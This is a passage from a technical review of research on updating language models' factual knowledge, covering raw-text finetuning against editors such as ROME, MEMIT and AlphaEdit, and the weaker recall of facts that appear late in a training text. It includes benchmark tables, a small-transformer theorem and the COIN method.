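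These two studies support gradient training as an editing method, but they are weaker evidence for raw-text updates. Yang and colleagues trained on short answers to given prompts and left the prompts out of the loss. Xiong and colleagues came closer to raw-text training because their answers were whole passages, so the loss covered ordinary prose. But every passage followed a question, and the model was tested on reproducing the whole passage, which measured recitation rather than the ability to answer questions about individual facts.

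### The direct test

Zhou and colleagues compared raw-text training with the rival editors on questions about individual facts. They gave UnKE and AnyEdit the question that comes with each passage in the dataset. AlphaEdit can't take a passage, so they used a variant, AlphaEdit-D, that edits the model with triples. The table gives ROUGE-L F1 scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | AKEW, unfinished sentences | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, questions |
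|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 35.3 | 13.6 |
| AlphaEdit-D | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| Raw text, LoRA | 46.6 | 41.0 | 23.7 |
| Raw text, one layer finetuned | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |

Finetuning one layer on raw text did best on all three tests. Its advantage was largest on the unfinished sentences, which closely follow the passages' wording. For example, the prompt "Marek Edelman spent a significant portion of his life" nearly repeats the words of its passage. On AKEW's questions, where the wording differs more, raw-text training improved on the unedited model by only six points.

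That gain is small partly because the answers are long-winded. On AKEW's questions, recall rose from 42.5 to 60.9, but precision rose only from 35.4 to 38.4. The edited model's answers contained much more of the reference, but also a lot of other text. In an example from UnKEBench, a LoRA-trained model correctly named the parents of the biologist Kalevi Kull, then added details about his birth certificate and other parts of his biography. A reader would get the right answer, so F1 understates how much the model learned, although the rambling is also a fault.

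Other answers were wrong. According to one AKEW passage, the actress Blanchette Brunoy began her career in the 1930s. The model completed a sentence about this with "the 1990s" after finetuning on the passage, 1927 after editing using AlphaEdit-D, and "France" after editing using AnyEdit.

AlphaEdit-D scored low even though its triples came straight from the test questions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that separate edits from one passage conflict. This is plausible because these editors store facts about a subject at a single token, the last one in its name. In "Marek Edelman was a" and "Marek Edelman was known for his involvement in", the model has read the same words by the time it reaches "Edelman", so the key there is identical. A matrix can return only one value for each key, and that value must serve every fact about Edelman. Raw-text training doesn't have to store everything at a single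 token. AlphaEdit-D's low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of making several edits about one subject more than any general weakness of triples.

UnKE and AnyEdit barely changed the scores. Zhou and colleagues think these methods attach the passage to the constructed question, so the model doesn't recall it when asked other questions. That fits the methods' near-perfect results when the test repeats the original question. However, UnKE partly succeeded on sub-questions in Deng and colleagues' tests, which used a different model and measure, so the edits may carry over to other questions better in other set-ups.

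Raw-text finetuning did even better on Llama3-8B without instruction tuning, scoring 59.4 on unfinished sentences, 50.2 on AKEW's questions and 54.6 on UnKEBench, while AlphaEdit-D scored between 33 and 40. This may be because a plain passage resembles all the text a purely pretrained model was trained on, whereas an instruction-tuned model has also been trained on text in a chat template. The large effect of the template in Xiong and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this explanation.

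This is good evidence that training on raw text beats these editors at teaching a model the facts in a passage. It doesn't settle whether raw text is the best thing to train on, because the comparison leaves out Xiong and colleagues' finetuning on a question followed by the passage, and finetuning on a separate question and answer for every fact. It also scores only what the model learned, without a matching locality score for each method, so an editor that changes the model more may look better.

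### Questions that combine several edits

The largest gap between finetuning and the other editors comes from MQuAKE. Zhou and colleagues used all 3,000 items of one of its subsets. The table shows how often the new answer was likelier than the old one:

| Method | All questions | Two facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama3-8B | 29.2% | 20.3% | 29.2% |
| MEMIT | 33.8% | 27.1% | 31.4% |
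| AlphaEdit | 40.2% | 36.0% | 34.5% |
| ROME | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.4% |
| Finetuning | 71.7% | 76.3% | 67.4% |

When the researchers instead required the model's output to match the new answer exactly, finetuning scored 5.6%. They don't report exact-match scores for ROME or the other methods they compared, so these results don't show whether finetuning keeps its lead when a model has to produce the answer.

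The probability test is very lenient, since the unedited model passes it 29% of the time. A model can also pass without combining any facts. In one item, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state. The question is who heads the state of which Santos is a citizen, and the edits change the correct answer from Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa, the Portuguese president, to Mnangagwa. Training on the second edit could make "Mnangagwa" more likely after almost any question about a head of state, and the model would then pass whether or not it connected Santos with Britain. Asking who heads some third country would help detect this shortcut.

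Exact-match scoring is too strict, so the true rate of correct answers is probably above 5.6%, but there is little reason to think it is near 71.7%. The test is also weak evidence about prose, because MQuAKE's edits are single statements made from triples.

### Loss on the whole text or on the answer

Two experiments compare training on the loss over a whole text, as a raw-text update does, to training on the loss over the answer alone. Their main results conflict.

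Gangadhar and Stratos finetuned GPT-J on 10,000 statements at once and found that computing the loss only on the answer improved the edit score, the harmonic mean of success, generalization and locality. Zhou and colleagues made the same change when finetuning on MQuAKE and got worse results.

| Model and measure | Loss on whole text | Loss on answer only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ZsRE edit score | 44.8 | 58.3 |
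| GPT-J, CounterFact edit score | 52.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-J, consistency of generated text | 31.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama3-8B, MQuAKE, new answer likelier than old | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama3-8B, MQuAKE, exact match | 5.6% | 0.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Answer-only loss does as well or better when the test measures how the model ranks or predicts a short answer, but worse when the model has to write. Consistency in the table, which measures how similar the edited model's generated text is to a reference text, fell sharply under answer-only loss even as the edit score rose.

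The gain on ZsRE came from locality, which rose from 21.4% to 32.9%. This makes sense if predicting the filler changes the model in ways the edit doesn't need. Success fell slightly, from 99.9% to 97.6%, and accuracy on rephrased prompts fell from 98.9% to 91.7%. On CounterFact, by contrast, success rose and locality fell slightly.

Zhou and colleagues attribute finetuning's lead on MQuAKE partly to training on the whole text, but their own comparison gives this little support. On the measure where finetuning beats ROME by 30 points, computing the loss on only the answer lowers finetuning's score by less than half a point. The whole-text loss mattered more for exact match, but even there finetuning got only about 169 of 3,000 items correct, up from about 13, and the rival methods have no exact-match scores for comparison.

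Gangadhar and Stratos also found a way to teach the facts while largely preserving the model's ability to write. They kept the answer-only loss, added paraphrased prompts and unrelated facts to the training data, and included ordinary next-token loss on random Wikipedia articles with a weight of 0.1. The CounterFact edit score was 84.8, about level with MEMIT's 85.8, and consistency returned to 29.2, close to the original model's 29.4. So the answer-only loss taught the facts, and next-token prediction helped by preserving the model's writing ability.

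Answer-only training can still work for short answers. Yang and colleagues used it and reached success rates near 100% with free generation after adding a token that marks the end of each answer. For a passage, though, someone has to decide which words count as answers, and if the whole passage counts, the loss is almost the same as in a raw-text update.

### Half a million real updates

Most of these experiments used invented facts. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, instead built a benchmark, WikiBigEdit, from real changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They compared successive snapshots of the database, filtered the new and changed triples, and had a language model turn them into 506,035 question-answer pairs. The updates come in eight chronological batches.

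ROME and MEMIT failed almost immediately. Applied one edit at a time to Llama-2-7B, both broke the model within a few hundred updates. WISE, which stores edits in separate weights to avoid this kind of damage, lasted longer but was back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 updates. LoRA finetuning did better, and better still when the researchers merged the weights after each batch, taking a weighted average of the old and new versions. They also tested retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged, stores the updates in a searchable memory and puts the two closest matches into the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy over the eight batches was:

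| Method | Updated facts | Rephrased questions | Questions combining two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 46.9% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| LoRA | 62.8% | 56.3% | 43.2% |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8% | 59.8% | 47.7% |
| Retrieval | 99.2% | 86.2% | 49.7% |

This time the procedure favored finetuning, because LoRA made ten passes over each batch of tens of thousands of facts, while ROME and MEMIT processed facts one at a time. To test how much this mattered, Thede and colleagues gave MEMIT 10,000 edits at once. The model no longer collapsed, but its accuracy on the updates was still lower than before any editing. Processing edits one at a time therefore explains the collapse but not MEMIT's poor results overall.

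The gains from finetuning are modest, and the starting accuracy makes them hard to interpret. The five models tested answered 41% to 50% of the questions correctly before any update, although Thede and colleagues elsewhere describe 82% of the items as unsolved. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking 3,000 items from WikiBigEdit and excluding every fact that any of their three models already got right. On Llama-3-8B, their finetuning reached 98.9% on the updates and 73.8% on rephrased questions, while AlphaEdit reached 64.7% and 51.2%. This shows that finetuning can add thousands of real facts to a model, but not that it can add half a million in sequence. Both studies trained on questions and answers, so neither tests how well a model would learn the same changes from news reports or encyclopedia articles.

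Retrieval was far more accurate on single facts, but it roughly doubled the time needed to produce an answer. Its near-perfect score on the updates is unsurprising, since the memory contained the test questions themselves. It helped much less with questions that combine two facts, because the search found both necessary facts only about 10% of the time. Even when it did, the models often failed to combine them.

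## Facts late in a text are recalled worse

After training on a text, models answer questions about its opening much better than questions about the rest. This is the best-documented failure of raw-text updates, and it contradicts the strong version of the argument, under which an edited model should be able to answer questions about any part of a passage. An average score for the whole passage can hide this difference.

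### The perplexity curse

The problem first appeared as a gap between how well models predicted a text and how well they answered questions about it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 models on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. They made ten passes over the articles with the 7B model and five with the 70B model, then asked questions about 256 of the films. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

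| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| After training on the articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| After instruction tuning as well | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Untrained, with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

After training, perplexity on the articles was about 1, so the models could predict nearly every token. But the 7B model still failed on about 70% of the questions. Jiang and colleagues (not the AnyEdit group) named this the perplexity curse. In their experiments, lower perplexity went with better answers, so it seems necessary for learning the facts but far from sufficient.

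They suspected that the way documents present facts caused the problem. A sentence in the middle of the article on *Oppenheimer* begins "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" and doesn't name the film. To answer "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?", the model must have connected that sentence to a title that appeared much earlier. Their questions weren't labeled with the answer's position in the article, so they couldn't check whether the facts the model failed to recall came from later sentences.

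### A sharp drop after the first sentence

Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, built a similar dataset, Wiki2023+, in which every question is linked to the sentence that answers it. They finetuned models on 2,385 film articles, with about 100 passes over the data, and tested them on questions about 500 of the films. Llama-2 7B could answer only 1.1% of the dataset's questions before training. The published version of the study, Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers more models. The table shows exact match by the position of the sentence that holds the answer:

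| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 58.1 | 8.7 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.4 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

In every model, accuracy drops sharply after the first sentence and then stays low. In four of the five models, accuracy is lower for the second sentence than for the third.

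Exact match probably exaggerates the drop. In one article, the second sentence names two stars and the last summarizes critics' opinions. Such answers are harder to match word for word than a director's name. On F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, Llama-2 7B scored 54.0 for the first sentence, 20.5 for the second and between 30 and 38 for the rest. The drop is still large, but from the third sentence on it is much smaller than with exact match.

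### Position or content

The first sentence of a film article usually gives simple facts, such as who directed the film. Saito and colleagues point out that later sentences may contain more complex facts, so position alone can't explain the low scores. To isolate the effect of position, they moved the first sentence of every article to the second, third, fourth or fifth position, trained a separate model on each version of the dataset, and asked only about that sentence. The facts, their wording and the questions stayed the same, but accuracy still fell when the sentence came later. A missing film name can't explain this result, because the first sentence normally names the film.

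They also ran the reverse test on Mistral 7B, moving later sentences to the front. Accuracy rose from 27.2% to 38.6% on facts in the third sentence, and from 22.4% to 37.2% on facts in the fifth. But Mistral scored 67.6% on facts that were originally in the first sentence, so the move closed only about 30% of the gap. The rest presumably comes from later sentences having harder facts, longer answers or less explicit wording. The fall from 40.9% to 6.3% in Llama-2 7B is therefore real, but it shouldn't be attributed to position alone.

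Invented texts offer more control. Saito and colleagues wrote biographies of 3,000 people, each with nine facts in the same order and the person's full name in every sentence. Llama-2 7B correctly recalled the first fact, the birthday, 98.4% of the time and the last, the hobby, 78.7% of the time. The decline was uneven, since favorite food, the seventh fact, scored 94.2%. The decline was also much smaller than on Wikipedia, perhaps because each sentence had the same form for every person and could be understood on its own.

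The nine facts differ in kind, so some may be easier to recall than others. In the published version, Saito and colleagues removed this difference by using texts that each list items of one kind. Some list five languages a person speaks, drawn at random from 363, and others list ten random strings of letters and digits. The models still recalled later items worse in both, though on the random strings accuracy fell less for the Mistral family than for the Llama family. The effect also appeared in yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given language was a person's fifth, where accuracy for the last position was close to chance.

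Uneven practice during training could also explain the worse recall of later facts, but this is unlikely. Saito and colleagues mixed the documents with thousands of questions and answers about other films, to teach the model how to retrieve what it had read. Most of these questions concerned early sentences, so the models may have had more practice answering questions about the first sentence. But when the researchers sampled questions from later positions more often, Llama-2 7B's average exact match rose only from 14.9% to 15.6%. The mixed training still makes these experiments an imperfect model of a raw-text update.

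### What a model can predict without the preceding text

To test how the models had stored the facts, Saito and colleagues first measured perplexity on the whole articles with moved sentences. It was almost exactly 1.00 for every model, so the moved sentence was easy to predict in its place. They then measured perplexity on the moved sentence without the sentences that had come before it in training. The later the sentence had appeared in the article, the higher its perplexity, which closely matched the decline in question answering.

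This is some of the strongest evidence on the subject. The researchers scored the same sentence every time and varied only its position in training, so neither the sentence's difficulty nor the wording of the test can explain the change. The model had learned the sentence better as a continuation of the earlier sentences than as a statement about the film.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, had found something similar with GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model. They trained it until it could recite most of a set of passages given only their titles or numbers. Then they numbered the sentences in each passage and asked for one at a time, with questions such as "What is sentence [1] of Document #2033?" The task requires no understanding of the passage, and they had trained the model on examples from other passages. It still reproduced only 34.5% of the sentences exactly,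 and most of those were first sentences. With the passage in the prompt it reproduced 97.0%, so it could follow the request.

When the model recited the whole passage before giving the sentence, accuracy rose to 98.5%. The later sentences were therefore in its weights, but it could recall them only by starting at the beginning. Reciting also helped with ordinary questions about a passage, raising exact match from 26.7% to 59.7%. Part of that gain arises because reciting the passage puts the answer in the model's context, where it only has to find it.

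### The same decline after a single edit

These experiments trained models on hundreds or thousands of texts at once. Zhou and colleagues looked for the same effect after editing a model with a single passage, using the ordered questions in AKEW. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on plain passages with no questions mixed in. They compared one-layer finetuning, LoRA and AdaLoRA, and tested each model with unfinished sentences and questions.

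Scores fell toward the end of the passage in all of these conditions. Between the first position and the last group, which covers everything after the sixth, ROUGE fell by up to 56.0% and BERT Score by up to 38.3%. In a later comparison, one-layer finetuning lost 41.8% on ROUGE and 30.5% on BERT Score. Scores on UnKEBench also fell, but less steeply. Its questions aren't in passage order, so the researchers had a language model sort them, and sorting errors may have made the drop look smaller.

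The training data contained no questions, so this result removes the main doubt about the earlier study. But Zhou and colleagues didn't move facts around, so position and content vary together in their data. The drops also compare raw scores, which include true facts the models may have known before the edit, such as Edelman's activism, the subject of the first question about him. The main evidence that position itself matters is therefore still the moved sentences and the artificial lists.

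Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AKEW, replicated the decline in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026). They tested five editing methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of passages. Recall fell toward later questions, although question order only roughly tracks position in the passage. Recitation was again much better than recall of individual facts. After one-layer finetuning on passages based on UnKEBench, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the passages perfectly when given the original question, but only 34.8% of its answers to questions about individual facts contained the complete key phrase.

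The five methods included UnKE and a related purpose-built editor, and all five trained the model on a question followed by the passage. So the decline isn't limited to raw-text updates, and a developer can't avoid it by switching to one of these editors.

None of these studies measured whether models also recall late facts worse when they learn them in pretraining. Saito and colleagues only finetuned existing models, because a controlled experiment on a full pretraining corpus would be too difficult. Zhou and colleagues suspect that pretraining has the same effect. If it does, important facts may still be recalled well because they appear in many texts and at many positions.

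### Restoring the preceding text

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to context reliance, in which a model recalls a fact only when given the text that preceded it in training. Questions normally omit that text, and the later a fact appears in the passage, the more text is missing. If this is right, adding the text to the question should restore recall.

They tested this by measuring the probability an edited model gave to the correct answer, with and without the original preceding text before the query. They made sure the added text didn't contain the answer, so the model couldn't copy it. For the Edelman passage, such a test would put the opening sentence about his life in London before "Marek Edelman was known for his involvement in" and measure the probability of "the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising during World War II".

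Without the added text, the probability of the answer was much lower for later facts, but it recovered almost completely when the text was added. This shows that the edit had changed the model's weights in a way that supports the later facts, so the lower probability wasn't due to a complete failure to learn them.

It is less clear that the model needs that particular text. Relevant context makes an answer easier to guess even for a model that has never seen the passage. "Polish-Jewish" and "activist" both make the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising a likelier guess, although neither contains the answer. Wu and colleagues ran an unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on passages of new facts and found that its loss was lower for later parts of the passage. The same happened when they shuffled the sentences, so the later words were more predictable because more text preceded them, not because the passages ended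 with easier material.

Some of the recovery would therefore probably occur without any edit. Giving the unedited model the same added text and subtracting its gain would help to show how much. It would also help to give the edited model a different text about the same person, such as a paraphrase of the opening. If only the original wording restored the answer, the model would be relying on the passage itself, but if any relevant text worked, the added text might just be a cue to the subject. Zhou and colleagues report neither control.

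The perplexity test on moved sentences doesn't have this problem, because it never adds context. Together, the two tests are good evidence that context reliance exists and contributes to the decline, but they don't show that it causes the whole decline. Zhou and colleagues also argue that context reliance follows from how gradient steps work. Both groups tried changes to training that reduce it, such as Saito and colleagues' method of replacing some input tokens with random ones.

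### Larger models and longer training

The two main studies appear to conflict on model size. Saito and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. In their table, Llama-2 70B does better than the 7B version at every position, and the 13B version does at least as well as the 7B. Zhou and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found that the decline was steeper in larger models.

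Both can be true, since a model can improve everywhere and still improve most on the opening. Llama-2's scores show how much depends on the measure:

| Model | First sentence | Sixth or later | Drop in points | Drop as share of first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.9 | 10.7 | 30.2 | 74% |
| Llama-2 13B | 58.1 | 14.7 | 43.4 | 75% |
| Llama-2 70B | 65.3 | 22.8 | 42.5 | 65% |

The drop in points is larger in the 13B and 70B models than in the 7B, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues. As a share of the first score, the drop is smallest in the 70B model, which agrees with Saito and colleagues. A very small model may have a flat curve only because it learned little from any part of the text. For someone who wants to update a model, the accuracy at each position matters more than the slope, and the larger Llama models are more accurate. But even the 70B model misses roughly three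 quarters of the facts after the first sentence.

Size may also matter less than other differences between models. Mistral 7B had an average exact match of 31.8%, about the same as Llama-2 70B's 31.7%. Saito and colleagues don't know whether Mistral's architecture or its training data is responsible. The largest model in these studies had 70 billion weights, so it's unknown how steep the decline is in the largest current models.

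More training on the same text mostly doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct for 10, 20 and 30 steps, and each time recall was clearly worse for facts later in the text. When the model was tested with questions rather than unfinished sentences, extra steps sometimes made its answers much worse. When Saito and colleagues doubled the training of Llama-2 7B, accuracy improved for the first sentence but only slightly for the others. This suggests that the model could have learned more, but that repetition mainly strengthened what it could already recall.

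The one exception was Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral 7B, which improved at later positions too when Saito and colleagues doubled its training on Wiki2023+. But doubling its training on the lists of random strings caused a large drop in recall after the first sentence, so longer training isn't a dependable remedy even for that model. Jiang and colleagues found that more passes usually raised average accuracy. This doesn't contradict the other results, because better recall of the opening sentences alone can raise an average, and they didn't record where in the text each answer appeared.

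### Text in the prompt

All of these models do much better when they can read the text. When Saito and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B the correct article along with each Wiki2023+ question, it answered 90.6% correctly, as judged by ChatGPT. The best of their trained models, answering from its weights, got 50.8%, even though some of those models were ten times as large and had trained with the random-token method. A real retrieval system would do somewhat worse than 90.6% because it would not always find the right article. But the comparison shows that the questions are answerable and that most of the difficulty is in recalling the facts from the weights.

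Models also have trouble with position when the text is in the prompt, but this is a different problem, which researchers call "lost in the middle". Models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports a pronounced drop for middle positions in reasoning tasks, mainly when the model had failed to retrieve the relevant text from the prompt. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) finds that the distracting effect of a misleading passage follows a U-shaped pattern across positions in the prompt.

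Facts learned by training show no such recovery at the end. In Llama-2 70B, accuracy was 27.2% for facts in the second sentence and 22.8% for those in the sixth and later ones. The prompt in those tests contained only a short question, so the model did not have to find the answer in a long text. A developer can deal with the prompt problem by reordering the passages before the model reads them, but recall of a fact stored in the weights depends on the order of the training text, which can no longer be changed when a user asks a question.

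## Why recall depends on the preceding text, and training losses that reduce this

Zhou and colleagues argue that context reliance follows from next-token training itself, though it might instead come from how researchers have run their edits. They support their argument with a theorem about a very small transformer. Several groups have tried to reduce this reliance by changing the loss or the training text.

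### One gradient step in a small model

The theorem uses a model from *Scan and Snap*, a 2023 paper by Tian, Wang and colleagues on how attention develops during training. The model has one attention layer and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing each token's $e^{\text{logit}}$ by the sum of $e^{\text{logit}}$ over the whole vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

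Suppose the model attends to only two of the earlier tokens. Token $p$ is relevant to the fact, while token $q$ just happens to be in the text. In the Edelman passage, $p$ might be "Edelman" and $q$ might be "bustling", from the description of London. The target, which is the token that training should teach, might be "Warsaw". Each token has a row of weights, $Y_p$ or $Y_q$, that holds its contribution to every logit. If the two tokens receive attention $s_p$ and $s_q$, the logits are

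$$\text{logits} = \frac{s_p Y_p + s_q Y_q}{\sqrt{s_p^2+s_q^2}}$$

Before the edit, $Y_p$ gives a weight of $r$ to a few old continuations, and $Y_q$ gives the same weight to a few others. Neither row favors the target. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then raises the target's weight in both rows, in proportion to the attention each token received:

$$\Delta Y_p[\text{target}] = \eta\,\frac{s_p}{\sqrt{s_p^2+s_q^2}}\,\bigl(1-P(\text{target})\bigr)$$

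The formula for $q$ has $s_q$ in place of $s_p$. The last factor starts close to 1 because in a large vocabulary the target's initial probability is close to zero.

Now let the two tokens receive equal attention, and set $r = 0.71$ and $\eta = 0.6$. Each token then has a share of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, so the step adds 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.42 to the target's weight in each row. The logits are:

| | Target | Best old continuation |
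|---|---|---|
| Before the step, $p$ and $q$ present | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the step, $p$ and $q$ present | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After the step, only $p$ present | 0.42 | 0.71 |

With both tokens present, the target becomes the top prediction. Without $q$, all the attention goes to $p$. The old continuation then gets the full 0.71 from $p$'s row, but the target gets only 0.42 because the rest of its support was in $q$'s row, so the model predicts the old continuation again.

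The theorem states this for any ratio of attention $\delta = s_q/s_p$, with $r = 1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and a step size between $1/(1+\delta^2)$ and 1. The proof has a small gap because it compares the target only with $p$'s old continuations. If $q$ receives more attention than $p$, then $q$'s old continuations have higher logits, and the step size must be larger than $\delta/(1+\delta^2)$. For $\delta = 2$, the minimum is 0.4 instead of 0.2. The result still holds, but for a narrower range of step sizes.

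Zhou and colleagues call context reliance an "inherent consequence" of gradient-based optimization, but the theorem shows only that one step can produce it. They chose $r$ and $\eta$ to produce the failure, and with a step larger than 1 the model would predict the target even without $q$.

The arithmetic behind the theorem is more general, though. Without $q$, the target keeps 71% of its logit, which is the cosine of the angle between the mix of tokens in training and the mix at test time. A similar effect occurs in the feed-forward layers that these edits actually change. If a matrix receives a key vector $k$ during training, a gradient step shifts its output for any other key $k'$ in proportion to $k^\top k'$. Late in a passage, $k$ carries information from much of the preceding text, so the key that a short question produces may overlap with it only partly. This partial overlap is a better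 reason than the theorem to expect context reliance in real edits.

### What happens after more steps

Real edits take more than one step. Zhou and colleagues say it's unclear whether further steps strengthen or weaken the effect, but their model is simple enough to compute those steps by hand. The figures below extend their example and aren't in their paper.

A second identical step raises the target's weight in each row to 0.85. When only $p$ is present, the target now scores 0.85 against 0.71 for the old continuation, so the failure lasts only one step. But real models recalled late facts poorly even after 10, 20 and 30 steps. Also, $q$ is not the only cause of the failure after one step. If the training text had contained only $p$, the target would have reached 0.60, which is also below 0.71.

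A large difference in probability does last. The edits stop once the loss falls to 0.01, when the model gives each correct token a probability of about 99%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this requires a target logit of about 15 when both $p$ and $q$ are present. With only $p$ present, the logit drops to 10.6 and the probability to 55%. If $q$ received twice as much attention as $p$ during training, the probability without $q$ is about 2%.

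This agrees with measurements by Zhou and colleagues in real models, where the answers to late questions became much less likely when the preceding text was missing. The theorem doesn't fully explain wrong answers, because the target still has the highest logit. For the model to give an old answer instead, $p$ would have to favor that answer far more strongly than the theorem assumes, which is plausible when an edit contradicts something the model learned well in pretraining.

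The small model may also explain why extra steps on the same text don't help much. Each step is proportional to $1-P(\text{target})$, where the model calculates the probability from all the preceding text. Once that text makes the answer almost certain, the steps shrink to almost nothing, even if $p$ alone gives the answer little support. Wu and colleagues call this "context-induced difficulty underestimation" because the preceding text makes later tokens easy to predict, so the loss understates how much the model still has to learn. Their remedy, FOVEATED, can be added to existing editing methods.

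The theorem also covers only training on a single example. Tian and colleagues proved that when the same small model trains on many sequences, its attention shifts toward tokens that appear with only one next token, and away from tokens that appear with many. Over a large body of text, "bustling" comes before many different words, so it should lose attention. With one example, nothing distinguishes it from "Edelman". Training on one text may therefore contribute to the problem as much as next-token prediction does, which would favor the weaker version of the argument. Their proof ignores word order and assumes very long sequences, so it is only suggestive about real models.

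### Cutting the context short

The simplest way to stop a model from relying on earlier sentences is to train it on each sentence separately. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, recall of later facts improved slightly, but recall of early facts became much worse. They attribute the decline to lost references between sentences. For example, a sentence in the Edelman passage begins "He also worked as a cardiologist", which on its own doesn't say who "he" is.

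Lost references can explain why later facts improved so little, but not why early ones got worse, since the opening sentence names its subject. If the model trained on the sentences one after another, the later ones may have overwritten the earlier ones, as happened when Yang and colleagues made one edit at a time. Recall still declined toward the end of the passage even though the model had no earlier sentences to rely on, so some of the decline must have another cause, such as harder facts or unclear pronouns. Replacing each pronoun with a name before splitting the passage would be an easy way to separate these explanations.

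Zhou and colleagues' own method, COIN, keeps the passage whole and adds two terms to the loss. For the first, the edited model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last $k$ tokens. Call the first prediction $F_t$ and the second $S_t$, where $t$ is the number of tokens that come before the predicted one. The alignment loss averages the difference between them over the passage:

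$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\ \sum_v F_t(v)\log\frac{F_t(v)}{S_t(v)}$$

The sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two predictions are identical. The window is very short, with $k=5$ for instruction-tuned models and $k=10$ for base models.

The consistency loss protects the rest of the model's knowledge:

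$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \|(W-W_0)K_0K_0^\top\|_F^2$$

Here $W_0$ and $W$ are the edited matrix before and after the change, the columns of $K_0$ are up to 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A change that affects the layer's output on ordinary text makes this term large. AlphaEdit removes such changes with a projection, whereas COIN only penalizes them. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the usual next-token loss and $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less.

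On AKEW, COIN reduced the drop in ROUGE between the start and end of a passage from 41.8% to 22.9%, and the drop in BERT Score from 30.5% to 19.1%. It also raised the average scores. The table gives ROUGE-L F1 for Llama3-8B-Instruct with each combination of the added losses:

| Added to next-token loss | AKEW, unfinished sentences | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
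| Consistency loss | 51.8 | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Alignment loss | 58.6 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Both | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement to reduced context reliance, but the table supports this mainly for unfinished sentences. On AKEW's questions, adding only the alignment loss slightly lowered the score, because the answers contained more of the reference but also more other text. The consistency loss, which has nothing to do with context, helped more on both sets of questions. Adding the alignment loss to the consistency loss did help, so the two seem to work best together. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern on AKEW. Zhou and colleagues measured the smaller drop across positions only for the full method, so it's unclear how much of it comes from the alignment loss.

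COIN also requires more computation. In a straightforward implementation, a 100-token passage adds 99 short inputs to every training step. Zhou and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile.

### What a five-token window leaves out

Many facts need more context than COIN's window provides. In the Edelman passage, the five words before "Warsaw" are "for his involvement in the", which don't name anyone. The alignment loss therefore trains the model to predict "Warsaw" after those words whoever the text is about. The test sentence "Marek Edelman was known for his involvement in" ends with nearly the same words, so the model could complete it correctly without connecting the uprising to Edelman. This might be why the alignment loss helped a lot with unfinished sentences but little with questions.

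A simple check would be to give the edited model the same unfinished sentence about someone else. If it still produced the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising, COIN would have made recall depend on a phrase instead of the passage. The consistency loss may not prevent this, since it keeps the layer's output stable on typical Wikipedia text rather than on sentences that resemble the edit. Zhou and colleagues found that COIN preserved performance on GLUE, a set of general language tests, after 256 edits at once, but GLUE wouldn't reveal this kind of error.

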